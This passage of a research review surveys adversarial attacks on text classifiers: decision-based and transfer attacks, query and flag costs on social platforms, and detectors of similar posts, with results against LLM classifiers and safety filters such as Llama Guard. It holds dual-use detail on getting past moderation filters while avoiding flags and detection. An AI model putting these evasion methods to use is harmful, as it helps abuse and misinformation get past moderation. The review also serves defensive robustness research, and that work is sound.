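I is the importance of the position just changed, and Q is the quality of the whole text. LBA learns the importance from earlier verdicts. If f(j) is the number of times that a change at position j has been among those that flipped the verdict, then

I(x′) = e^f(j) / [e^f(1) + e^f(2) + … + e^f(n)]

for a text of n words. Before any flips, all positions are equally important. The exponential makes differences grow quickly, so a position with three more flips than another gets 20 times its importance. TextHacker passes its weights through a function that levels off, because Yu and colleagues found that large gaps could leave the search stuck.

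Quality is a weighted sum of four measurements:

Q(x′) = 0.25 × similarity + 0.50 × reduction in changed words + 0.15 × grammar + 0.10 × fluency

The similarity term compares x′ with the original text, and the second term compares the share of words changed in x′ with the share changed in the starting text. The grammar term is 0 if the candidate has more errors than the current text, and 1 otherwise. For fluency, LBA uses GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how predictable the wording is. As printed, the fluency term rises when the wording becomes less predictable. This is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues intend and is probably a misprint.

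LBA then compares the candidate x′ with the current text x* and calculates an acceptance rate:

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)])

Here g is the probability of moving from one text to the other, which LBA derives from each text's similarity to the original. The ratio of the two g terms is e^(S(x*) − S(x′)), where S is that similarity, so this part of the rule slightly favours the less similar text, while the quality term favours the more similar one.

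Suppose the last change was at D, which is credited with one flip, and the candidate changes A, which is credited with two. Quality rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and similarity from 0.80 to 0.85. The importance ratio is 2.72, the quality ratio is 1.10 and the g ratio is 0.95. Their product is about 2.8, so α is 1. For the reverse move, α would be about 0.35.

LBA draws a random number between 0 and a set limit β, and submits the candidate only if α is larger. If β is 1, LBA would always submit the first candidate and would submit the second about 35% of the time. Rejecting a candidate uses no query, because the attacker's own computer does all these calculations. An accepted candidate becomes the current text whatever the verdict, so the search can continue from a text that failed to fool the model. If the candidate does fool the model, LBA tries to restore more original words and updates its record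 of the best result.

The learned importance helps more of LBA's queries succeed. On short film reviews, 22% of the candidates it submitted during the search flipped the verdict when it used quality alone, and 29% did when it also used the learned importance, so most queries still failed.

### What LBA achieves

Guo and colleagues gave each attack three query budgets, based on how many queries TextFooler needed on the same dataset. With the smallest budgets against BERT, LBA changed far fewer words than TextHoaxer, the next-best decision-based attack.

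| Texts | Query budget | Words changed: TextHoaxer | Words changed: LBA | Similarity: TextHoaxer | Similarity: LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 21.6% | 14.0% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| News | 100 | 25.4% | 14.3% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 17.2% | 8.2% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 14.1% | 4.2% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

LBA's advantage over HQA-Attack shrinks as the query budget grows. With 150 queries on short film reviews, both reached a similarity of 0.87, although LBA still changed fewer words.

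They also attacked three large language models prompted to classify reviews. The table gives LBA's success rate with the smallest budget, followed by the share of words it changed.

| Victim model | Short film reviews, 50 queries | Yelp reviews, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, for comparison | 90.7%, 14.0% | 97.1%, 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6%, 14.9% | 63.1%, 12.9% |
| Vicuna | 96.6%, 11.4% | 74.7%, 9.8% |
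| GPT-4o | 71.7%, 19.8% | 50.7%, 22.3% |

The language models resisted the attack better than BERT did on the longer reviews. A small version of GPT-4o was the hardest to fool, and the attack had to change about a fifth of the words to succeed. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

Many of the successes on short texts are doubtful because the changes may also have altered the text's correct label. When Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, it gave the expected label to 91.5% of the original short film reviews but to only 66.2% of those that LBA had altered to fool BERT with 50 queries. Multiplying LBA's 90.7% success rate by 66.2% suggests that about 60% of the attacks produced a text that fooled BERT and kept its original label. On Yelp reviews, the judge gave the expected label to 94.7% of the altered texts, close to the 98.4% for the originals.

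Human volunteers gave similar results. When the attacks had 100 queries per short review, volunteers assigned the expected label to 70% of LBA's texts and 65% of HQA-Attack's. In the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, whose main tests allowed 1,000 queries, volunteers assigned the expected label to 87% of HQA-Attack's texts. The two groups of volunteers may have judged differently, but a small query budget gives an attacker less opportunity to repair a bad random start.

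### Working outwards from the original text

Some researchers think that starting from a badly damaged text is a mistake. LimeAttack starts from the original and recovers the missing ranking of words by importance by hiding several words at a time. It submits about as many masked copies as the text has words, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the verdict from which words are present. Each word's weight in this model serves as its importance.

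This works on the toy filter, where single deletions revealed nothing. Suppose the attacker hides each word with a probability of one half, and that hiding a word removes its contribution to the score. The message then passes 7 times in 8 when A is hidden and only 1 time in 8 when it is visible. For B, C and D, it passes 5 times in 8 when the word is hidden and 3 times in 8 when it is visible. Hiding any of the other four words makes no difference to the pass rate. The attacker can therefore tell from the verdicts that A matters most, but can't separate B from C, because hiding either has the same effect on the verdict even though their weights in the score differ. With only eight masked copies, the estimates would also be rough.

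Zhu and colleagues tested how much the ranking helps by comparing LimeAttack with a version that chose words at random. With 1,000 queries on short film reviews, the ranking raised the attack's success rate against BERT from 30% to 39%.

In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring words individually misses combinations. Their attack looks for a small set of words that preserves the verdict however the rest of the text changes. In the toy filter, keeping A while hiding other words at random preserves the flag 7 times in 8. Keeping both A and B preserves it every time, so this pair is a "pivot set", and altering the pair lowers the score to 0.35. To save queries, PivotAttack runs more trials on the sets whose value is still in doubt. Liang and colleagues report that it beats seven earlier decision-based attacks with 100 queries per text. LBA was not among them, and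 the tests of LBA included neither PivotAttack nor LimeAttack, so it is unclear which direction of search is more efficient.

### How far the gap to score-based attacks has closed

Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler and TextBugger using BERT's scores and the same query budgets as the decision-based attacks. The decision-based attacks all have the same success rate because they use the same random start.

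| Texts | Average words | Query budget | TextFooler | TextBugger | Decision-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 50 | 13.7% | 32.6% | 90.7% |
| | | 150 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 94.6% |
| News | 43 | 100 | 16.1% | 23.9% | 78.0% |
| | | 300 | 55.9% | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 200 | 32.2% | 38.4% | 97.1% |
| | | 600 | 80.1% | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 400 | 40.3% | 44.8% | 87.3% |
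| | | 1,000 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 93.3% |

The attackers with less information succeeded more often at every budget. TextFooler's method explains much of this. On a 20-word review, it can spend up to 20 of its first 50 queries ranking the words. That leaves about 30 queries, too few to test all 50 possible replacements for even one word. A random start changes several words at once and can succeed within a few queries.

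The budgets were equal, but TextFooler rejects replacements that take a sentence too far from its original meaning. The random start has no such limit. Limiting the changes can greatly lower the success rate. On short film reviews with 100 queries, the decision-based attacks in this comparison fooled BERT 94% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also allowed 100 queries but counted a success only if the attack changed less than 10% of the words, which means a single word in a 20-word review. Their best attack succeeded 29% of the time.

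Yu and colleagues ran a fairer test, giving every attack 2,000 queries and counting only texts with less than 25% of their words changed. They compared TextHacker with a genetic search and the swarm attack, both of which are score-based. Against BERT, the swarm attack was stronger than the genetic search on all five datasets.

| Texts | Swarm attack, with scores | TextHacker, with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
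| Short film reviews | 74.4% | 73.1% |
| News | 45.8% | 63.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 47.9% | 63.2% |
| Long film reviews | 60.3% | 81.5% |
| Yahoo questions | 64.7% | 87.2% |

TextHacker matched the swarm on short reviews and clearly beat it elsewhere, except at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the swarm did slightly better on all three collections, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points with 500 queries. However, the swarm needs so many queries that it is a weak representative of score-based attacks when queries are limited.

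Another comparison, in *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), can't measure the value of seeing scores. TextFooler, which uses scores, produces worse texts there than the paper's own decision-based attack. But the paper reports the same accuracy after every attack and attributes this to a shared random start, which the normal version of TextFooler doesn't use.

In these tests, verdicts alone were enough to match or beat several well-known score-based attacks within a limited query budget. An attacker who also sees scores is no worse off, since they could ignore the scores and run LBA. The results show that TextFooler and the swarm use their early queries poorly. Neither comparison included score-based attacks that need fewer queries, such as the learned attacker of Zang and colleagues or the greedy version of ToxicTrap. Neither used a toxicity filter, where replacing an insult with a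 random synonym may remove the abuse along with the flag.

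## What queries cost on a live platform

In the experiments so far, researchers ran the victim model on their own computers or called a commercial service, and a program could submit thousands of versions of a text at almost no cost and without consequences. Commercial services may charge for each query, which Guo and colleagues give as one reason to keep query budgets small. Someone who tests a message on a social media platform has to post it. Each post takes time and belongs to an account, and a flagged post may bring a penalty. Readers can see any post that passes, including the attacker's half-finished versions.

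Some attacks may take too long to be practical on a live platform. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, estimate that social media sites let a user submit between 10 and 100 posts a day. At that rate, the 1,134 queries that TextFooler averaged on full film reviews would take between 12 days and almost four months. They based the estimate on help pages from companies that make post-scheduling software, and a platform's own limit can be much higher. For example, X (formerly Twitter) allowed 2,400 posts a day in October 2023.

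### Capping posts and penalising flags

A cap on total posts affects the two attacks on the toy filter about equally, since the score-based attack took 11 queries and the decision-based attack took nine. A penalty for flagged posts hurts the score-based attack more. If a platform suspends an account at its fifth flag, the score-based attacker loses the account on the fifth query, while still ranking the words. The decision-based attacker draws only two or three flags and finishes the attack.

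Running out of queries also hurts the score-based attacker more. If the platform allowed only eight posts, this attacker would have no version that passes. The decision-based attacker would have one from the first query, and by the eighth only B, C, D and H would still be altered.

Przybyła and colleagues note that users typically see only a decision such as "rejected", not a score such as 27% credible. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, doubt that any security system would return scores. They add that if one did, existing score-based attacks would be easy to notice, because these attacks start from the original input and are flagged repeatedly.

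Debenedetti and colleagues propose measuring an attack by its total cost:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the cost of each. Q_flagged is the number the classifier flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flag. If c₀ is 1 and c_flagged is 1,000, the score-based attack on the toy filter, with 11 queries and 10 flags, costs 11 + 10,000 = 10,011. The decision-based attack, with 9 queries, costs 9 + 3,000 = 3,009 when three are flagged.

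To estimate a realistic ratio of unflagged to flagged queries, Debenedetti and colleagues looked up the rules that two platforms published in October 2023. Facebook stopped users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload 1,000 photos to an album. X suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guess meant five to ten. They conclude that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. The estimate is rough and depends on how long the attack lasts. On X, 2,400 posts in one day divided by ten violations gives a ratio of only 240.

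### Image attacks that avoid flags

Debenedetti and colleagues then tested five decision-based attacks on an image classifier, counting a query as flagged if the classifier put it in the original image's category. Between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged, depending on the attack. The Boundary Attack had the highest rate, with 3,843 of its 4,555 queries flagged.

Many of these flags come from binary search, which most of the attacks use repeatedly to find the point between the original image and an altered one where the classifier's decision changes. Each step tests the midpoint and discards the half that can't contain this point. With 10,000 possible positions, the search takes about 14 queries, and the classifier flags about half of them.

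The researchers compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with a single egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can likewise start from the unflagged image and move towards the original in small steps until the first flag. This draws only one flag but can take 10,000 queries. As a compromise, the attacker can take up to 100 large steps, then up to 100 small ones within the last large step. This draws two flags and takes at most about 200 queries.

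They added the single-flag search to RayS, an attack that looks for small changes spread across the whole image, and tested the modified attack on a commercial detector of sexual images.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

Under their cost formula, the modified attack becomes cheaper once a flag adds about as much cost as an ordinary query. Modifying other attacks helped much less. The modified HopSkipJump, which estimates the best direction from many random trials, drew 32% to 45% fewer flags but needed at least 350 times as many queries.

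Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also have a cost. They calculate that the modified HopSkipJump can make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, 100 flags use up ten accounts. At the daily limit of 2,400 posts per account, the million unflagged posts would use up about 400 more, assuming the attacker opens a new account after reaching the limit instead of waiting until the next day.

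Their own search accounts for the cost ratio. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the first test is a tenth of the way from the unflagged image to the original, where a flag is less likely than at the midpoint. The search then divides the remaining distance in the same way. With equal costs, this is ordinary binary search, and as the cost of a flag grows, it approaches the one-step-at-a-time search. At a ratio of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much.

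Salmani and colleagues also change how attacks estimate which way to move an image. Existing attacks try random changes around a point where the verdict flips, so about half of these trials are flagged. The new method tries them further into the unflagged region and gives more weight to those that are still flagged. At a ratio of 1,000 and the same total cost, the two changes together roughly halved HopSkipJump's final distortions.

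### What applies to text

All of these experiments used images, but the cost formula works equally well for text, since anyone can count how many versions of a message a filter flags. The search methods are harder to transfer to text because an eight-word message can't be changed in 10,000 tiny steps the way an image can. Salmani and colleagues name this as an obstacle to using their method on language models.

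Decision-based attacks on text already avoid some flags by starting from a version that passes, but their later stages can draw many more. When LBA attacked short film reviews, about 71% of the candidates it submitted during its search failed to change the verdict. If a platform flagged posts at that rate, LBA would reach seven violations after about ten search queries. Even its budget of 50 queries could allow many violations, because it counts flagged and unflagged queries alike.

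### Misinformation classifiers with and without a cap

Two related sets of experiments show most clearly how a cap on queries affects text attacks. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that tests attacks on classifiers for propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan (strongly one-sided) news. Each task has 400 to 416 texts to attack. The target classifiers are BERT, two sizes of Gemma (a language model that Google released in 2024) and a small neural network.

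BODEGA records the number of queries but sets no limit, because the researchers expected real limits to vary widely between services. Its main measure, the BODEGA score, is 0 if the classifier's verdict on a text stays the same. Otherwise, it is the altered text's similarity to the original in meaning multiplied by its similarity in spelling, each on a scale from 0 to 1. BODEGA also reports the share of texts whose verdict changed. This share differs slightly from the attack success rate because it includes texts the classifier got wrong before the attack.

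The strongest attack overall was BERT-ATTACK, which ranks words by their effect on the score and uses BERT to suggest replacements. It changed the verdict on 90% of the news articles, using an average of 910 queries per article. The larger language models were not consistently safer. On false claims, the best attack on the larger Gemma model had a BODEGA score 27% higher than the best attack on BERT.

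The 2024 paper by Przybyła and colleagues used the same tasks and victims but allowed only 50 queries per text. It introduced TREPAT, an attack that uses a language model to rephrase the text:

1. TREPAT splits the text into sentences or shorter fragments and asks the language model for several rephrasings of each.
2. It compares each rephrasing with the original and separates the differences into small changes of one or a few words.
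3. It applies these changes one at a time and submits the results, keeping the five versions that lower the score of the original verdict most.
4. It stops when the verdict changes. If it runs out of changes first, it asks for new rephrasings of the best version so far.

A simpler version skips the second and third steps and submits the rephrasings whole. The table shows the share of texts whose classification changed, averaged over the four target classifiers.

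| Task | Average words | BERT-ATTACK, no cap (average queries) | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, small changes, 50 queries | TREPAT, whole rephrasings, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% (76) | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| False claims | 41 | 83% (153) | 32% | 42% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 | 62% (860) | 6% | 18% | 22% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 90% (910) | 0% | 17% | 30% |

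The cap of 50 queries hurt BERT-ATTACK most on long texts. It ranks words using one query each, so on a 700-word article it runs out of queries before it replaces anything. When Przybyła and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random order, BERT-ATTACK changed the classifier's decision on 18.5% of the news articles, slightly more than TREPAT with small changes. TREPAT's articles stayed much closer to the original meaning, with an average similarity of 0.94 against 0.67, so the language model's main contribution on long texts was better wording.

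The high rates for whole rephrasings call for more caution. On the propaganda sentences, the rephrasings' similarity to the original was only 0.41 to 0.56, depending on the victim, against 0.71 to 0.75 for small changes. Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's text closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. This comparison doesn't show how many of the texts kept their meaning.

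TREPAT outperformed other attacks when limited to 10, 50 or 100 queries. At 250, attacks designed for unlimited queries began to catch up. TREPAT might do less well against a toxicity filter, because its language models often avoided crude or sensitive wording and produced euphemisms that differed too much from the original.

The cap of 50 queries makes these tests more realistic, but the attacker still sees scores. TREPAT also starts from the original text and stops at the first version that changes the verdict, so if the filter flags the original, it flags every version before the last. An attack that succeeds on its 25th query would draw 24 flags, well above the seven violations that led to a restriction on Facebook.

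Someone who posts many messages can use what they learn from early queries to make fewer later. Przybyła and colleagues describe an earlier attack, XARELLO, that learns which changes tend to work against one classifier, so it needs far fewer queries for later texts. They note that this may not work if the platform updates its filter often.

### Detecting runs of similar posts

A platform can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. Most attacks submit many slightly different versions of the same text or image, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a "stateful" detector, which remembers past queries and compares each new one with them, whereas an ordinary filter judges each query separately.

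*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a simple form of the method. The detector stores a user's last k queries and calculates the average distance between them and the next one. If the average is below a chosen threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears its memory.

In the toy example, suppose k is 3, the distance is the number of words in which two versions differ, and the threshold is 2. The score-based attacker's fourth query is the message without C. It differs from the original in one word and from the versions without A and without B in two words each, so the average is 1.67, below the threshold, and the detector reports an attack. The decision-based attacker's fourth query also has an average distance of 1.67 from the first three, so the detector catches both attackers on the fourth post, while the five-strike rule stopped only one of them.

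Flagging almost identical posts can also catch innocent users, such as someone who corrects a typing error and posts again, or a shop that repeats its opening hours every morning. Lowering the threshold for how much two posts can differ would cause fewer false alarms but miss attacks that change several words at a time. False alarms are probably a bigger problem for text than for images, since people often repeat greetings, slogans and quotations word for word.

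An attacker with several accounts can weaken a detector that examines each account separately. The detector in the toy example makes no comparison until an account's fourth query, so it would miss nine queries spread evenly over three accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with recent queries from all users. It reduces each image to a short fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little, making it practical to search millions of past queries. *AdvQDet* (2024), a later paper on detecting such attacks, agrees that Blacklight withstands attacks from multiple accounts.

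In tests on images, Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to six queries. It caught over 90% of the queries from every attack except the Boundary Attack, while the 2019 detector caught under 2%. When attackers continued after the first detection, Blacklight rejected every query it caught and no attack succeeded, compared with 78% to 100% of attacks against the 2019 detector.

Li and colleagues expected few false alarms because innocent users rarely submit such similar images, and they left text to later work. On social media, comparing posts across all accounts would also catch thousands of people sharing the same joke or campaign message. A platform could reduce these false alarms by checking only posts similar to ones it has already flagged, but it would miss the unflagged versions that make up most of a cautious decision-based attack.

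Blacklight also has limited storage and clears its records periodically, for example every day or two. An attacker could wait for each reset before posting again, but at one post every two days, even the nine-query attack on the toy filter would take more than two weeks.

Avoiding penalties for flagged posts can make an attacker easier to catch with a detector of similar posts. The image attacks by Debenedetti and colleagues draw fewer flags by making more unflagged queries, and each extra query gives such a detector another near-copy to find. The attacks were not designed to avoid these detectors. Making fewer queries in total helps against both defences, and *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the risk of detection as a reason to do so. Its attack on text uses the results of earlier queries to decide when it can skip a new one.

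## Substitute models: attacking a copy instead of the target

An attacker can avoid testing posts on a platform by practising on a substitute model, which can be a downloaded classifier for the same task or one the attacker trains on public data. The attacker can run any of the attacks described so far against the substitute, using only computing time, and can see its scores and gradients as well as its decisions. The attacker then posts the text that fooled the substitute and hopes that the platform's classifier makes the same mistake.

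Suppose someone doesn't know the toy filter's formula but has trained a substitute on similar messages. It has the same threshold of 0.45 and scores the message as

s′(x) = 0.10 + 0.30a + 0.05b + 0.10c + 0.05d + 0.20e

where e equals 1 if the word E appears unaltered. Both models give the original message 0.80, and both give A the most weight. But the substitute gives too little weight to B and D, and it treats the harmless word E as a sign of abuse. An attacker who follows its weights alters A first, then E, then C.

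| Words altered | Substitute's score | Toy filter's score | Platform's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | Flagged |
| A and E | 0.30 | 0.50 | Flagged |
| A, E and C | 0.20 | 0.40 | Not flagged |

An attacker who stops as soon as the substitute's verdict changes will post the version with A and E altered, and the platform will flag it. Altering C as well would have got the message through, even though it wasn't needed to fool the substitute. A text that fools the substitute by a wide margin is therefore more likely to transfer, although the extra changes make it harder to read.

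### Query-free is not the same as blind

An attack that uses a substitute is query-free because the attacker gets no output from the victim model before posting the finished text. A query-free attack is blind only if the attacker also knows nothing about the victim model. Someone with a substitute may know what data the platform trained its model on, what kind of network it is, or which public model it was built from.

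At the extreme, the attacker has an exact copy of the victim model. Anything that fools the copy will then fool the original, unless the platform adds randomness or processes the text differently first. This attacker can do everything a white-box attacker can without querying the victim. Many query-free attacks, unlike blind ones, depend on substantial knowledge of the victim model, so readers can infer little from "zero queries" in a paper's results about how much the attacker needed to know.

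### Why errors transfer

Zhu and colleagues, who created TaeBench, attribute transfer to the way deep-learning models learn. Models trained on the same or similar data often pick up the same features and draw similar boundaries between categories, so a change that moves a text across one model's boundary often moves it across another's. Researchers train many toxicity filters on the same few public collections of comments, and often start from the same pretrained language models, such as BERT. Openly abusive words also count heavily in most filters, as A does in both toy models. Errors don't transfer where models differ, as the toy models do over E.

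Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, measured how much less often attacks succeed when transferred to other models. They studied decision models, which take an instruction and a text and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgment or a score. They used the outputs of one such model, Jev, to make 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 inputs, then gave the same versions to five other models. Two language models also labeled the altered texts, and a success counted as "checked" only if both gave the original label. The rows for unsafe content and spam come from tests in which the models chose from a list of labels.

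| Task | Jev: all, checked | Five other models: all | Five other models: checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 69.7%, 36.6% | 38.9–51.9% | 12.5–22.5% |
| Unsafe content | 60.0%, 25.0% | 50.0–56.0% | 15.0–36.0% |
| Spam text messages | 81.2%, 64.6% | 22.4–56.1% | 10.2–43.9% |

Attacks on the unsafe-content task worked nearly as well when transferred to another model, while the success rate of attacks on the spam task usually fell by more than half. The spam results come from only 50 inputs and the unsafe-content results from only 60. All the rates are also higher than an attacker who posts a single version would achieve, because Lan and colleagues counted a success if any version of an input worked, and they made between seven and eight versions of each on average.

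### Three early attacks on toxicity filters

In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) based their attack on what they thought people who post could realistically know. They believed users probably get only weak signals from what the platform flags, but can download public datasets of comments labeled for toxicity.

The attack uses only the public data. Kurita and colleagues trained a very simple substitute, a logistic regression that gives each word a fixed weight, on about 1.8 million comments. They listed the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. Their program respelled every listed word in a text and repeated some of the text's harmless phrases at the end to dilute the abuse. It never checked whether the result fooled the substitute, which they used only to choose the words.

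They measured recall, the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches, before and after the attack.

| Victim model | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2% → 34.4% | 62.1% → 24.6% |
| fastText-based | 90.2% → 48.5% | 63.3% → 35.0% |
| ELMo-based | 88.7% → 56.9% | 59.6% → 35.0% |
| BERT-based | 91.4% → 59.7% | 72.1% → 34.2% |

The list came from comments but worked about as well on tweets, which supports the idea that different filters rely on the same words. Ten people rated the toxicity of 200 original or altered comments, half of them toxic, and Kurita and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the ratings of the two versions. But a list of 50,000 words must include many that are not abusive, so the program probably changed more of each text than a careful attacker would.

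In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) used a more powerful substitute, a neural network they trained on 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments released by Google's parent company, Alphabet. They ran the gradient-based attack HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded every character it changed. They then trained a second network, the attacker, on these records to predict which character HotFlip would change next and what it would put there. Training a network to imitate a slower procedure in this way is called distillation. The distilled attacker was 19 to 39 times faster than the versions of HotFlip that needed a similar number of changes.

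Gil and colleagues altered 136 toxic sentences until the substitute scored each one below 0.5, then submitted them to Perspective. This took five character changes per sentence on average. Perspective's mean score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, so on average it still scored the sentences as fairly toxic after the substitute had scored them as non-toxic.

They report that 42% of the sentences changed label, but this includes sentences that moved only from toxic to uncertain. Scores above 0.7 counted as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and everything between as uncertain, so a website with a threshold of 0.5 would still have flagged some of the uncertain sentences. TextBugger, which used Perspective's scores, had brought 60.1% of comments below 0.5. This kind of change made little difference to human readers. In a separate sample, annotators called 87.6% of the altered toxic sentences toxic, compared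 with 89.8% of the originals.

*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) gave the attacker a working classifier that differed from the platform's. The attack ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the substitute's score, then tries the 20 closest words in an embedding as replacements. The five systems attacked were NULI and vradivchev, both based on BERT; MIDAS, which combines three older networks; Perspective; and a simple list of offensive words. The table shows how many percentage points each classifier's detection of offensive tweets fell under attacks using an ordinary, ready-made embedding.

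| Substitute | NULI (61% before) | vradivchev (69%) | MIDAS (66%) | Perspective (68%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | – | 41 | 33 | 34 |
| vradivchev | 28 | – | 33 | 28 |
| MIDAS | 17 | 35 | – | 26 |
| Perspective | 20 | 36 | 30 | – |

Each of the two BERT-based classifiers lost the most points when the other was the substitute, as one would expect if a shared pretrained model helps errors transfer. The pattern is clearest for NULI, which lost 28 points when the substitute was the other BERT-based classifier and 17 to 20 with the other substitutes.

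Rusert and colleagues also tried to base the attack on how real users evade filters. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that existing classifiers labeled offensive. They reasoned that the remaining 8.5 million would include offensive tweets that automatic filters had missed and that users or moderators had later reported, although people delete tweets for many other reasons. They retrained the embedding on these tweets so that it would suggest replacements that people had already used.

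The retrained embedding helped against NULI, where the average loss rose from 22 points to 26. It made no difference against vradivchev and did slightly worse than the ordinary embedding against the other three. Using it also weakens the claim that the attacker had no contact with the victim model. The classifiers used to screen the deleted tweets were the same ones that Rusert and colleagues later attacked, except for Perspective, which was left out of the screening because of its query limits. The embedding was therefore shaped by millions of these classifiers' classifications, which a real attacker could obtain only by querying the platform.

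Perspective is the fairest test of the retrained embedding for this reason. On a larger collection, where it originally caught 97% of offensive tweets, its detection rate fell by 39 to 50 points. Some of that loss came from changes in meaning. Crowdworkers who compared 50 of the altered tweets with the originals judged that 31 kept the full meaning, 17 kept part of it and two kept none.

The classifiers in all three studies are now old.

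### How TaeBench's examples fared against other filters

The substitutes in TaeBench were three BERT-type classifiers that Zhu and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia comments or tweets. They filtered the altered texts for quality and submitted about 54,500 of them to four other moderation systems: the open-source program detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard, and NeMo Guardrails running on GPT-3.5.

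Their attack success rate is the share of altered texts that a system missed. Unlike the usual measure, it includes texts that the system would have missed even without alteration. An appendix gives the miss rates on unaltered toxic texts for three of the systems.

| System | Wikipedia comments: unaltered → altered | Tweets: unaltered → altered |
|---|---|---|
| detoxify | 9.1% → 36.2% | 17.8% → 36.1% |
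| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% → 21.7% | 24.9% → 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% → 77.2% | 26.8% → 67.4% |

Llama Guard's 77% is the highest rate in the study, but it already missed 44% of the unaltered Wikipedia comments. OpenAI's service did slightly better on the altered comments than on the originals, so there is no sign that the attack worked on it there. The comparison is rough, because the altered set can contain several versions of one comment and leaves out any that the quality filter judged non-toxic, so the remaining comments may have been easier to recognise as toxic.

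NeMo Guardrails missed only 8.9% of the altered comments and 7.3% of the altered tweets. But it also flagged 60% of a separate set of harmless comments, which the researchers had altered so that their substitute models would classify them as toxic. Llama Guard flagged 3% of these. A system that flags more text, harmful or not, will miss fewer attacks, so a low miss rate alone doesn't show that a filter is robust.

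Transfer can also help defenders. When Zhu and colleagues added TaeBench's examples to the training data of a DistilBERT classifier, its miss rate on altered Wikipedia comments fell from 75% to 15%. Anyone who runs a filter can make such examples with public substitute models before attackers post them.

### Building a substitute from unlabelled texts

The substitutes so far depended on labelled data or on a ready-made classifier. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, try to do without both. Their Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack (VDBA) starts with only the texts that the attacker wants to alter, without labels. It proceeds as follows:

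1. A public language model computes an embedding for each text, and a standard clustering method sorts the texts into two groups. The attacker treats the groups as labels and trains a substitute to tell them apart.
2. The attacker splits each group in two again, trains a further substitute on each split, and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues trained eight substitutes over three rounds.
3. Five existing attacks, including HotFlip, TextBugger and the swarm attack, alter each text to fool each substitute. With eight substitutes, that gives up to 40 candidates per text.
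4. The attacker discards weak candidates and submits the best of the rest.

The last step discards a candidate if the substitute's score for the text's original group falls by less than 0.35, or if the candidate's similarity to the original is below 0.85. It ranks the others by

3 × fall in score + similarity

A candidate with a fall of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 2.45, while one with a fall of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.86 scores 2.66 and is chosen. A candidate with a fall of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.80 is rejected because its similarity is too low, however well it fools the substitute. The minimum fall gives the attacker a safety margin, like the third alteration in the toy example.

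Wang and colleagues use an example from images to explain why such crude groups might be enough. If a substitute can only separate dogs from other things, a change that stops it from labelling an image as a dog should also stop a more precise classifier from labelling it as a corgi. They call this a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is the attack's success.

They also tested VDBA on three large language models, which they asked to label film-review sentences with one of five degrees of sentiment, or tweets with one of six emotions. They compared it with CT-GAT, an earlier transfer-based attack.

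| Victim model | Film reviews: CT-GAT, VDBA | Emotions: CT-GAT, VDBA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.2%, 35.4% | 16.2%, 27.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9%, 36.9% | 17.9%, 29.3% |
| Qwen2 | 27.4%, 46.0% | 24.2%, 36.4% |

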